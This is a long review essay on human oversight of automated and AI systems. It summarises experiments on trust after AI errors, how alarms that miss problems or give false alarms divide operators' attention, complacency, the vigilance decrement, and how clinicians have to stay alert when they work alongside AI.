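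In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found that an AI's error made people more doubtful of other AI systems. People generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes.

Other studies have found the opposite preference. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people were more likely to follow the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes both reactions as dependent on context and notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts.

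An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers does not fit that last point well. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each teacher a student's answers, a list of which were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh for some teachers' student, whose work deserved 8, and too lenient for others', whose work deserved 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

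When the original mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.6 points from the fair mark if they thought the original came from an AI, and 1.4 points if they thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the original mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

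The effect is real but modest. Leaving the mark at 5 would have put a teacher 3 points out, and teachers left a good part of that error in place whoever they thought had made it. The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although it is uncertain whether these groups differed from other teachers.

Teachers deferred to the AI only when it was harsh. Megalokonomou offered an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' answers only partly support this. They rated the AI as less able than a human marker whether or not its mark was harsh, though the difference was smaller when it was. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

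### Misunderstandings with a teammate

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, studied longer joint work rather than single pieces of advice such as forecasts and marks. Each of the 126 participants planned and wrote astronomy articles with a partner, either an AI based on the language model DeepSeek or a person the researchers had trained. The partner left out important information at one point and made vague remarks at another, such as "You should know what I mean."

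Vagueness did more harm than missing information, and the difference appeared to be larger when the partner was an AI rather than a human. This increase in the difference was very small for trust (d = 0.10, p = 0.044). For the quality of the work, it was only marginally significant (p = 0.079) and could easily be chance. Overall, participants did not trust the AI significantly less than the human.

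Even the finding on trust is doubtful. The paper's abstract attributes the loss of trust to the AI's omissions, but its results section attributes it to vagueness. Chen and Zhang also report that every participant experienced both kinds of misunderstanding but filled in the questionnaire only once, at the end. It is unclear how Chen and Zhang could link a person's trust rating to only one kind. The study therefore adds little to the case that people judge an AI teammate more harshly.

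### Why the findings differ

How wary people become depends partly on what they expected. Dietvorst's participants had just watched the algorithm fail, whereas Logg's had not. People may start with a high opinion of a machine and lose it quickly once they see an error. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes earlier research in which trust fell further among people who believed that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. Knowledge of AI may matter too. In *Navigating AI Fallibility*, Wang, Anyi and colleagues (2024) found that this knowledge affected how people's trust changed after an AI drew wrong conclusions about them.

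People with high expectations of an AI would be the most disappointed by a mistake, but they may also be the least likely to notice it. In the emissions experiment, participants who liked AI and automation accepted more wrong figures than those who were sceptical.

Whether people can see the cause of an error probably matters as well. When a colleague gives a wrong mark, a teacher can imagine that the colleague was tired or rushed, and will expect better next time. If people think an AI cannot learn, they have reason to expect the same mistake again. Someone who can see what went wrong may doubt the AI only in similar cases. None of these experiments compared errors with visible causes to errors with hidden ones.

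The studies also measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecaster people chose, Chen and Zhang measured stated trust, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far teachers corrected an error in front of them. Correcting an error takes effort, so corrections may not reflect what people think of the AI. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer figures as wrong when they also had to type in the correct ones.

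The mismatch between stated trust and correction was clearest among the teachers. On average they were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade students, yet they corrected its harsh marks less than a colleague's. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. But each teacher saw only one wrong mark, so the experiment cannot show whether catching an AI's mistake would make them check the next mark more carefully.

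## How does watching the AI take attention from a person's own task?

When a person grows wary of an AI and looks at it more often, they have less time for their own task. Suppose a dispatcher answers emergency calls while an AI system on a second screen assigns the ambulances. She needs 50 seconds of every minute for the calls, which are her own task. Each look at the AI's assignments takes 3 seconds, including the time to turn to the other screen and find her place in her notes again. Three looks a minute take 9 seconds and leave her 51, which is enough for the calls. Then the AI sends an ambulance to the wrong street, and she starts looking eight times a minute. That takes 24 seconds and leaves her 36, which is 14 seconds less than she needs for the calls.

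These numbers are made up, but they show why watching the AI can suddenly start to take time from a person's own task. Her first three looks use spare time. After that, almost every second she spends on the AI comes out of the time she needs for the calls. In a quiet hour, when the calls need only 30 seconds a minute, she could look ten times without taking any time from them.

A dispatcher can read only one screen at a time because the eyes see fine detail only in a small area. Her working memory can also hold only the few things she is thinking about, so while she works out whether an ambulance is heading the right way, she may lose the house number a caller has just given. Lewis and Gutzwiller (2023), in *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment*, describe a theory called threaded cognition, in which people can do several tasks at once if the tasks need different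 abilities. A pilot can listen to the radio while watching the altitude. But only one task at a time can use the part of the mind that manages tasks, so people mostly handle demanding tasks by switching between them.

### How misses and false alarms divide attention

An alarm should make most of these looks unnecessary. In a model that Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens based on Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance, the number of looks an alarm saves depends on which errors it makes.

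If an alarm often misses problems, its silence doesn't mean that all is well. The operator has reason to keep checking the raw data, such as the gauges behind the alarm, and this takes attention from their own task. When the alarm sounds, it is almost certainly right, so the operator responds at once. If an alarm rarely misses problems but often gives false alarms, the operator can safely ignore the gauges while it is silent. But each alert is doubtful, so they may finish what they are doing before they respond, or check the gauges before they act. In its simplest form, the model therefore predicts that misses harm the operator's own task and false alarms harm the response to real problems.

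Dixon and Wickens tested this in two simulated drone experiments, published in 2006, with 32 and 24 participants. According to a later summary by Dixon and colleagues, more misses reduced only reliance, as the model predicts. More false alarms reduced compliance and seemed to reduce reliance too, but the measures of the pilots' own task were too insensitive to confirm this.

Wickens and colleagues then repeated part of this work with eye-tracking, in the drone study described in the first section. In the table below, the figures for gaze and camouflaged targets come from quiet periods. The figures for gauge failures come from busy periods, when pilots were also inspecting something on camera.

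| Alarm | Gaze on gauges | Gaze on camera image | Camouflaged targets found | Gauge failures caught | Time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 50.0% | 89% | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 58.7% | 82% | 100% | 4.8 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 11.3% | 56.4% | 75% | 42% | 23.3 s |
| Prone to misses | 18.6% | 45.5% | 61% | 58% | 14.8 s |

Much of this fits the model. Pilots whose alarm was prone to misses looked more at the gauges and less at the camera image than those whose alarm was prone to false alarms, although the camera difference fell just short of significance (p = .06). When the miss-prone alarm did sound, pilots looked at the gauges within about 4 seconds, as fast as those with a perfect alarm. False alarms did the most harm to failure detection, the task the alarm was meant to help with. In busy periods, pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms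 caught fewer than half of the failures, while pilots with no alarm caught 92%. In quiet periods every group caught every failure, so an unreliable alarm reduced detection only when pilots' attention was already short.

Two results fit less well. Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms looked at the gauges about as much as pilots with no alarm, even though the alarm missed only one failure in ten. Pilots with no alarm also found more camouflaged targets than pilots with a perfect alarm, who spent more time looking at the image. With about ten pilots in each group, this difference could be chance, but it suggests that more time on a task does not guarantee better work.

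All four groups still did about equally well at the pilots' most important job, which was flying the drone and reporting on the target sites. The pilots seem to have made time for the gauges by cutting back on the less important search for camouflaged targets. Measuring only the flying would not have revealed this effect.

### When false alarms cost the own task too

Dixon and colleagues designed a more sensitive test of whether false alarms affect reliance. Their 32 students used a joystick to hold a drifting cursor on a target, a task where any lapse of attention quickly causes errors. The students also watched a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. To spot a failure, they had to work out the gauge's value from a bar and a needle, then decide whether it was within a given range, for example within 800 of 5,500.

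Each student did 80 half-minute trials, and the gauge failed in half of them. One group's alarm gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures. Another group's alarm missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. A third group had a perfect alarm, and a fourth had none. The researchers measured tracking only in the seconds before any failure or false alarm, so the time students spent responding to alerts could not affect the result.

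Students whose alarm gave false alarms but never missed tracked much worse than students with a perfect alarm or none, with an average error of 243 compared with roughly 100 to 130. If false alarms reduced only compliance, these students should have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, and tracked as well as students with a perfect alarm. The group whose alarm was prone to misses averaged 182, but the difference between the two faulty alarms was not significant. The experiment therefore shows that false alarms also harm a person's own task, but not that they harm it more than misses do.

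Students whose alarm was prone to misses responded to its correct alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as with a perfect alarm. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds and still accepted about a third of its false alarms.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons why false alarms make people watch the gauge when the alarm is silent. The frequent alerts may themselves be disruptive. People may also check the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster, though students with this alarm took longer to decide. Finally, false alarms are conspicuous and annoying, so people who notice many of them may conclude that the whole system is bad without considering which kind of error it makes. This would fit Sibley and colleagues' finding that twice as many people noticed a false alarm as noticed a miss.

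An experiment from the same laboratory found that more false alarms can help people do their own task. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a traffic display for aircraft on course to pass within three miles. An alert on the display was right about three-quarters of the time. In 80 encounters, it made ten misses and ten false alarms for one group of 12 pilots, and four misses and 16 false alarms for another 12.

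The second group's tracking error was about 11% lower. They were also much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic. Wickens and Colcombe could only partly explain this improvement. These pilots responded about a second later when the tracking was easy, and the delay may have given them a better view of where the other aircraft was going.

The two experiments made different comparisons. Dixon and colleagues compared an alarm that gave many false alarms with a perfect one. Wickens and Colcombe varied the balance between misses and false alarms and had no group with a perfect alert, so false alarms could still have reduced reliance in their experiment, as long as misses did more harm. The alerts also differed in how informative they were. In the experiment with the hard gauge, the alarm prone to false alarms sounded on 72 of 80 trials, and 44% of its alerts were false, compared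 with 28% of the traffic alerts. People may still trust an alarm's silence despite a few false alarms, but not when the alarm sounds nearly all the time.

Having the AI flag more of the assignments it is unsure about can either save the dispatcher time or take more of it. Suppose that at a high threshold for flagging, the AI misses many bad assignments, so she still looks at the screen six times a minute, which takes 18 seconds. At a lower threshold it misses few, so she needs only two looks, which take 6 seconds and save her 12. But each extra flag takes her 8 seconds to check, so she gains 4 seconds a minute if the lower threshold adds one flag a minute and loses 4 if it adds two.

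The rarer real problems are, the larger the share of those flags that will be false. For example, an alarm might catch 90% of problems and sound in 5% of cases where nothing is wrong. About 5% of its alerts would be false if half of all cases were problems, but about 85% would be false if only one case in a hundred were. Roughly half of the encounters in Wickens and Colcombe's simulation were conflicts, far more than a pilot would meet in real airspace, and the researchers warned against assuming that their result would hold where problems are rare. An alarm for a good AI model's mistakes would also tend to give a high share of false alerts, because those mistakes are rare.

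Spoken alerts can reduce the competition for attention because they leave the eyes free, though the person still has to stop and think about them. In the traffic experiments, some alerts were spoken and others lit up the border of the display, which pilots could see without looking away from the tracking task. When there were fewer false alarms, detection was more accurate with the spoken alerts and tracking was no worse. When there were more false alarms, the spoken alerts may have disturbed the tracking slightly, though the difference could be chance.

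### How reliable does an aid have to be?

If an aid makes enough mistakes, checking it takes more effort than doing without it. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined results from about twenty earlier studies. They found that people on average did worse with an aid than without one when the aid was less than roughly 70% reliable. The results of the drone study, whose researchers called the alarms 60% reliable, are consistent with this.

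The threshold is only approximate. Wickens and Colcombe, citing the same synthesis, put it at about 75% and added that people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore. Researchers also calculate reliability in different ways. The drone alarms were "60% reliable" because they made four errors for every ten failures, which doesn't count the time they were correctly silent. Dixon and colleagues used the share of trials on which the alarm was right. Other researchers use the share of problems that an alarm catches and leave out false alarms. By that measure, the miss-prone drone alarm was 70% reliable.

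The minimum reliability at which an alarm is useful must also depend on how well the person does alone. The drone pilots caught 92% of failures without help even when they were busy, so an alarm that missed three in ten could help them little. An equally poor alarm could still help someone who would otherwise notice only a third of the problems.

Later experiments give the threshold mixed support. In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack (2025) had 48 people manage four flight-like tasks on one screen. They kept a cursor centred, watched for warning lights and drifting scales, set radio frequencies, and kept two fuel tanks at the right level. Only the cursor task was ever automated, and the automation either worked all the time, failed half the time, or was absent. Although 50% is well below the threshold, participants did not do significantly worse when the automation failed half the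 time than when they had none, nor did they do significantly better. Stasch and Mack suggest that participants coped because they knew they might have to take over at any moment and kept watching.

Their eye-tracking data supports that. On average, participants looked at the cursor task 476 times when they did it by hand and 234 times when the automation always worked. When the automation failed half of the time, they looked 465 times, almost as often as by hand. The figure would have been about 355 if they had watched the task closely only while steering by hand. They also rated their workload with this automation as no lower than with none.

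In the US Army study of 17 aviators, Ranes and colleagues compared automation that was 70% and 90% reliable. The aviators used both about equally, which suggests that 70% reliability was not low enough to make them give up on it. The more they used the automation, the better they scored, but they did not feel less busy. They may have spent the effort they saved on their other tasks or on watching the automation, but the study doesn't show which. The higher scores may also have other causes, because the aviators mostly chose when to turn the automation on.

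The 70% figure is a rough average for alarms and similar aids in simulators, and a poor guide to whether a particular AI is worth using. A language model that is right 70% of the time could save a lot of work if its errors are obvious at a glance. Even a model that is right 90% of the time might save very little if checking each answer takes as long as producing it without the model.

### Why busy people watch too little

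Because attention is limited, a person's own task can also take it away from watching the AI. Suppose the dispatcher's calls now need 58 seconds of each minute. The remaining 2 seconds are too short for even one 3-second look, so if she puts the calls first, nobody is watching the AI.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced this effect in a flight simulation. In four half-hour sessions, 40 people did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine noticed substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine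 switched.

The researchers also tested people who had nothing to do except monitor the system. They detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability was constant. This matters because it rules out the explanation that the failures were simply too hard to see. It also makes misplaced trust an incomplete explanation. A steady routine led people to overlook its failures only when they had other work to do. (People's attention can also fade because a watch goes on too long, which is a separate problem.)

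In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not cure it. This fits the idea that complacency comes from having too much to do, since a skilled operator with a full workload would be just as short of time as a beginner. Practice would be more likely to help if the cause were laziness or inexperience.

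The same person, with the same amount of attention, can fail in both ways, even though one failure can look like suspicion and the other like carelessness. After the AI gets a street wrong, the dispatcher watches it and falls behind on the calls. An hour later, with the phones ringing constantly and no recent mistakes to worry her, she catches up on the calls but stops watching the AI.

Looking less is not always complacent, though. Drone pilots with a perfect alarm were right to mostly ignore the gauges, but doing the same with an alarm that missed three in ten failures would have been complacent. Gaze data alone therefore can't show whether someone is complacent.

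### What people give up by staying ready

If people neglect the automated task because they put their other work first, telling them to prioritize the automated task should help. Stasch and Mack tested this by giving participants a weather report. In storms, participants were to put the cursor task first, and in good weather they were to treat all four tasks equally. After each trial, they got a score that rewarded switching between tasks less often in storms and more often in good weather.

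Participants who prioritized the cursor kept it closer to the centre in the first two seconds after the automation failed and they had to take over. The improvement was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. But averaged across all the automation conditions, they did worse on their other tasks, responding correctly to 13% fewer warning lights and scales and 16% fewer radio calls, and letting the fuel levels drift about a third further from the target.

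Participants with the stormy forecast also watched the automation more than they needed to when it never failed. They looked at the cursor 281 times, compared with 188 in good weather. The extra looks could not improve the cursor's position, because the automation did all the steering.

This is unusually direct evidence of the trade-off, because the same people did both parts of the job under both sets of priorities. But the researchers chose those priorities and scored participants on following them, so it doesn't show how people would divide their attention on their own. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a slow takeover would hurt the whole team's results compared with a missed radio call.

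The work also came in pieces that a person could take in at a glance. The programmer from the earlier sections can't check her AI agent's database changes that way. To judge one change, she may have to remember how several tables fit together, and by the time she returns to her payment page she may have forgotten what she was about to write. A 3-second look is a fair model of checking a gauge, but each look at an agent's code is likely to interfere much more with her own task, and it will strain her working memory more than her eyes. Her payment page will stay as she left it while she reads, though, so she can at least choose when to stop.

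### The seconds after an error

After an AI makes a mistake, people may check it more often for minutes or hours. An error can also narrow attention for a much shorter time. Lewis and Gutzwiller studied this effect just after people made their own mistakes, using the same kind of four-task screen as Stasch and Mack. Thirty-three students did all four tasks with one mouse, so they could work on only one task at a time.

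The students sometimes had to set a radio before its confirmation button disappeared. The researchers adjusted the time limit so that the students failed on about half of these attempts. Between a quarter of a second and three seconds later, a new radio instruction and a red warning light appeared together. The students had three seconds to click on the light.

When the light came on a quarter of a second after the radio task ended, students missed it 36% of the time if they had just failed, and 21% if they had succeeded. After one second, the figures were 19% and 7%. After two or three seconds, the difference was not significant. The effect seems to fade within about two seconds, but the test for a change over time was not significant, so the experiment does not establish how long it lasts.

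Students who had just failed also clicked on the radio panel an average of 2.2 times, compared with 0.25 for those who had succeeded. Lewis and Gutzwiller take this as preliminary evidence of cognitive tunnelling, in which a person stays fixed on one task and neglects others. A simpler explanation for some of the difference is that students who ran out of time were probably still clicking on the radio when the button vanished, while those who succeeded had finished with it. The researchers also could not decide at random who would fail, so a student whose attention had already lapsed might have missed both the radio deadline and the light.

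People in this experiment were reacting to their own mistakes, and the effect may be different when the mistake is a machine's. There is some reason to expect a similar effect, though. Lewis and Gutzwiller describe earlier research in which people slowed down after errors only when errors were rare. When errors were common, they slowed down after successes instead. This suggests that surprising events draw attention, and a mistake by an AI that is usually right would be surprising.

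They also recall the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which began with a faulty indicator light. The pilots became absorbed in the light and tried several times to fix it. They did not notice that the aircraft was descending, or see the display showing that the autopilot had switched off. A single accident can't show how often this happens, and the pilots were preoccupied for much longer than the second or so that separated the students' results. But it is an example of people losing track of their main task while dealing with a minor equipment fault.

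## How long can people stay vigilant?

Even when watching is their only task, people tend to miss more as time goes on. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, can begin within minutes, and training and motivation don't reliably prevent it.

Research on vigilance began during the Second World War, when British airmen searched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. The longer they watched, the more of the submarines' blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies in 1993.

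Mackworth had people watch a hand move around a blank clock face in small, equal steps. Occasionally the hand jumped twice as far, and the watcher had to report it. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Later experiments with many other tasks showed a similar pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

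According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The telephone message also encouraged watchers to try harder, so its benefit may not have come from the interruption alone.

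The size of the decline depends on the task. People detect bright, loud or long-lasting signals more steadily. They do worse when they have to inspect more ordinary events each minute, or when those events come at irregular times and leave no predictable moment to rest. They also detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, so a person supervising an AI system is more likely to miss each error if the system makes few of them.

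### What gets worse during a watch

A person who reports fewer problems may have become worse at telling problems from normal events, or may simply want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. It uses the hit rate, which is the share of problems the person reports, and the person's own false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal events they wrongly report as problems. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell the two apart:

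d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard normal curve. A person's criterion is how much evidence they need before they report something. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate both fall, d′ may stay the same while the criterion becomes stricter.

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether a loss of sensitivity or a stricter criterion for reporting problems explains the decrement. According to the Dalhousie review, John Swets concluded in 1977 that watchers consistently became stricter with time, while their sensitivity fell less often. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. Becoming stricter may be sensible if people learn during the watch that problems are rarer than they expected.

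The review adds a third possibility: people stop attending for part of the time. Suppose a watcher reports 80% of problems and mistakes 4% of normal events for problems, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. Later she daydreams for a quarter of the time and watches as before for the rest. She now reports 60% of problems and 3% of normal events. Her measured d′ falls to about 2.1 and her criterion looks stricter, even though her eyesight and standards were unchanged while she was watching.

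### Is watching too hard or too dull?

The two main explanations for why people become less vigilant over time suggest opposite remedies. According to the resource account, which the psychologist Joel Warm championed, watching is hard mental work that uses up attention faster than the mind can restore it, so designers should give the watcher less to do. According to the underload account, watching is so dull that people lose interest and their minds drift, so the watcher needs more to do.

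The accounts also make different predictions. If watching uses up attention, people should report effort and stress, and on more demanding tasks they should detect less and get worse faster. If boredom is the cause, people should do worst when they have the least to do.

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) first showed that the vigilance decrement occurs in a simulated automated car. Over a 40-minute drive, people detected fewer and fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they detected. They found monitoring demanding and distressing.

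Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a later study in which the same researchers varied the demands. Sixty licensed drivers, with an average age of about 20, sat in a simulated car that steered itself along a straight, foggy road at 60 miles per hour. They passed cars waiting at intersections, each visible for only a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out 38 cm into their lane, representing a hazard that the automation could not detect. The drivers had to press a button when they saw one of these cars.

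A car appeared every two seconds for half of the drivers and every four seconds for the others. Within each half, some drivers knew that the cars would alternate between left and right, while for the rest the side was random. The researchers took away the drivers' phones and watches and did not tell them how long the drive would last.

In the first ten minutes, even the best group detected only about 88% of the hazards. Accuracy then fell by 7% to 21%, depending on the group, and the only significant drop was between the first and second ten minutes. Drivers detected fewer hazards when cars came faster or on an unpredictable side. Over the drive, they became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones and more reluctant to press the button. Some of that reluctance may have come from the practice drive, where hazards were about twice as common.

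Much of this supports the resource account. Drivers rated their mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration above the midpoint of a standard workload scale, and their distress rose in every group. If the account is right, vigilance should also decline faster under heavier demands, but the evidence for that is weak. The most demanding drive had the largest drop and the least demanding drive the smallest, but with 15 drivers in each group, the differences were not significant. Workload ratings did not differ between the groups either, so drivers may not notice when a monitoring task becomes too hard.

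The experiment was also a poor test of underload, because both drives kept participants busy. Even the slower one required a quick judgement every four seconds, and most motorway driving is far less eventful than that.

Patricia DeLucia suggested that drivers might become complacent as they get used to the car driving itself. But these drivers had no video to distract them, and they found monitoring hard. So vigilance may also decline in people who are trying to monitor properly.

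### When there is little to do

*Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study, found that people's responses in a hazard-detection task slowed slightly over time when the car was partially automated, but stayed about the same when they drove it themselves. The simplest version of the resource account predicts the opposite, because driving by hand is more work than supervising a car and so should wear people out sooner. The paper suggests that driving held people's attention better. The effect was small, though, and there was no overall decline with time.

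*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (2021) tested 59 people in two simulated drives of about 48 minutes. They steered in one, and in the other they monitored the car with their hands on the wheel. Supervising the car revealed sleepiness that manual driving had masked. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* argues that the monotony of passive monitoring can lower vigilance even when effort hasn't tired the person.

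The decline may come later when the work is light and varied. In an experiment published in 2018, researchers at the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. The students did several kinds of small task, with about two tasks a minute in total. In the hardest, they judged whether automation had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph, where friendly tanks looked only slightly different. In an easier one, they counted green diamonds among other shapes. The automation recommended an answer each time, and the student confirmed or changed it. It was right 60% of the time for half of the students and 87% for the others.

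With the less reliable automation, accuracy on the tanks stayed fairly steady for 45 minutes, then fell over the next hour. It fell less with the more reliable automation, and accuracy in counting diamonds held up better. Students rated their workload at about 36 out of 100. By the end they felt much less engaged but no more distressed, which suggests boredom more than exhaustion.

In the last 15 minutes, accuracy on the tanks recovered sharply. The students could see on a map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and probably made a final effort. The recovery is hard to explain by depleted attention alone, because the students had no rest. The researchers thought attention might have declined slowly while motivation also fell, until the extra effort at the end made up for the lost attention. The time trends are rough, because students saw only seven to nine images of each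 kind every 15 minutes.

On the tanks, tired students accepted fewer of the automation's recommendations, although the researchers had expected them to accept more to save effort. Perhaps judging a recommendation was itself extra work, so tired students ignored it and decided for themselves. If so, someone who stops following an AI late in a shift has not necessarily become more critical of it.

### Minds that wander

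In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) asked people what they were thinking about while they supervised automation. Sixteen employees of ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, monitored an autopilot that steered a simulated drone around obstacles. Each did two sessions of about 50 minutes on different days. The autopilot chose the wrong way around an obstacle 40% of the time in one session and 7% in the other. About every two minutes, a question appeared on a second screen, and participants reported where their attention had been at that moment.

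The share of answers that described thoughts unrelated to the task, such as a memory or a recent meal, rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. People trusted the more reliable autopilot more than the one that went wrong four times in ten, but their minds did not wander significantly more when they supervised it.

When people's minds had wandered, they rated the task as less demanding, their pupils were smaller and they blinked slightly more often. These signs suggest that they were less engaged. But Gouraud and colleagues did not design the experiment to test whether mind wandering led people to miss errors. With only 16 participants, they could also have failed to detect a modest effect of reliability, and they point out that complacency may take longer to develop than their sessions allowed.

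Mind wandering may be a sign of underload, but it may also happen because tired people find it harder to control their thoughts. To separate these explanations, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, varied the wait between events and tracked how participants changed over a long session. Twelve people supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. Whenever the autopilot made a large change to the height, speed, heading or wing flaps, they had to judge whether it went in the same direction as the previous large change. These changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart.

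People responded more slowly after longer waits, taking about a quarter of a second more after the longest waits than after the shortest. Their eyes had also moved around the display less, with fewer but longer pauses. Ficarella and colleagues treat this as disengagement. As the session went on, people blinked more often and for longer, and their eyes paused more briefly, which the researchers treat as lowered vigilance. Disengagement and lowered vigilance probably involve different processes, because the pauses grew longer with the first and shorter with the second.

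So both accounts may be partly right, and people may both drift off during a long wait and tire over the session. The only evidence of tiring comes from their eyes, though, since their speed and accuracy didn't get worse with time. The eye movements also predicted performance only weakly. A statistical model that used them to predict whether each response would be fast or slow was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

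### Does an AI error restore vigilance?

An error can interrupt a dull watch, much as Mackworth's telephone call did. If the dispatcher's AI system sends an ambulance to the wrong street after an hour without a problem, she will probably watch the next few assignments closely. But the watch is still long and uneventful, so her attention may well fade again.

The idea that an error restores a person's ability to detect the next one, and that this benefit then wears off, is an inference only partly supported by direct evidence. In the driving experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, people looked at the road more after the car's first swerve, then soon looked less. That experiment measured where people looked, not whether they would have noticed another fault. The drone, hazard and mind-wandering experiments measured changes over a whole session and did not follow people minute by minute after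 a particular error.

In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who saw an early wrong diagnosis kept checking more for two hours. This is compatible with the vigilance decrement, which mainly affects people who wait for unannounced events, because an alarm signalled each time there was a diagnosis to check. An error may therefore have a longer effect on how carefully people verify the AI's answers than on how well they watch for problems it doesn't report.

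Several errors might also affect vigilance for longer than a single error does. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people trained with frequent signals did better in a later test than people trained with rare ones, regardless of how frequent the signals in that test were. The signals were ordinary laboratory targets, so it is uncertain whether a run of AI errors would have the same effect.

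### Permanent demands in healthcare

People watch more closely for a while after an error, but some systems are designed so that people always have to watch closely. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, calls these "vigilance dependencies". The term comes from 40 interviews from 2019 to 2021 with 35 people who developed, used, managed or regulated AI in English healthcare.

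When an AI system highlights areas of a chest X-ray, a clinician must cross-check each one. If a system that sorts cases by urgency puts too many unimportant cases on the urgent list, the clinician has to stay alert for the urgent ones. One clinician did not want an AI that "clutters my 'hot list' with junk". These demands continue even on days when the AI makes no serious mistakes.

Someone also has to search the parts of the image that the system hasn't highlighted. As one regulator explained to Macrae, a system might recognise a hundred kinds of abnormality and still be unable to identify a normal scan. A scan with no highlights may contain a problem that the system was never designed to find.

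The interviews record people's worries, and Macrae did not measure whether clinicians' attention declined. About half the interviewees were regulators, and the interviews took place before language models were widely used. Still, the concern fits the experiments. A radiologist who must confirm a long series of mostly correct highlights has a task much like that of Greenlee's drivers, who had to inspect many ordinary events to find a few real problems.

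Macrae describes an alternative called "vigilance augmentations", in which the AI supports a person's attention. For example, a clinician reads the scan first, and the AI then checks the reading for errors. One healthcare manager had wanted AI from the start as "just a hand to help spot the errors". The clinician still has to verify any disagreement the AI reports, but spends most of the time reading scans instead of waiting for the AI to make a mistake.

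## Does closer monitoring improve the team's performance?

Closer monitoring can improve a team's results, but only if the person can recognise errors and has attention to spare. Researchers have measured how many of the AI's errors the person catches, how well the person does their own task, and how good the joint result is. Monitoring can improve one of these outcomes while making another worse.

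Suppose the dispatcher's AI assigns 100 ambulances during a shift and sends four to the wrong place. If she glances at the screen now and then, she catches one of the four errors. If she watches closely, she catches three, but she also overrules two correct assignments that look odd to her and falls behind on her own work, keeping five callers waiting. Three ambulances go to the wrong place either way, because the two she wrongly overruled add to the one error she missed. A study that counted only the errors she caught would show a large improvement.

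### Looking without seeing

The life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues show that catching an error takes more than looking at the right information. In the first experiment, 14 of the 56 students diagnosed every fault by hand. The other 42 used one of three versions of an aid, which differed in how much of the repair they did. Over three 40-minute blocks, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed a 19th.

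Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice, only seven had skipped some of the checking. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error opened about as many readings as those who missed it, but they spent longer on each one than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual. While the aid was reliable, the two groups had spent about the same time on each reading, so their earlier pace did not predict who would miss the error.

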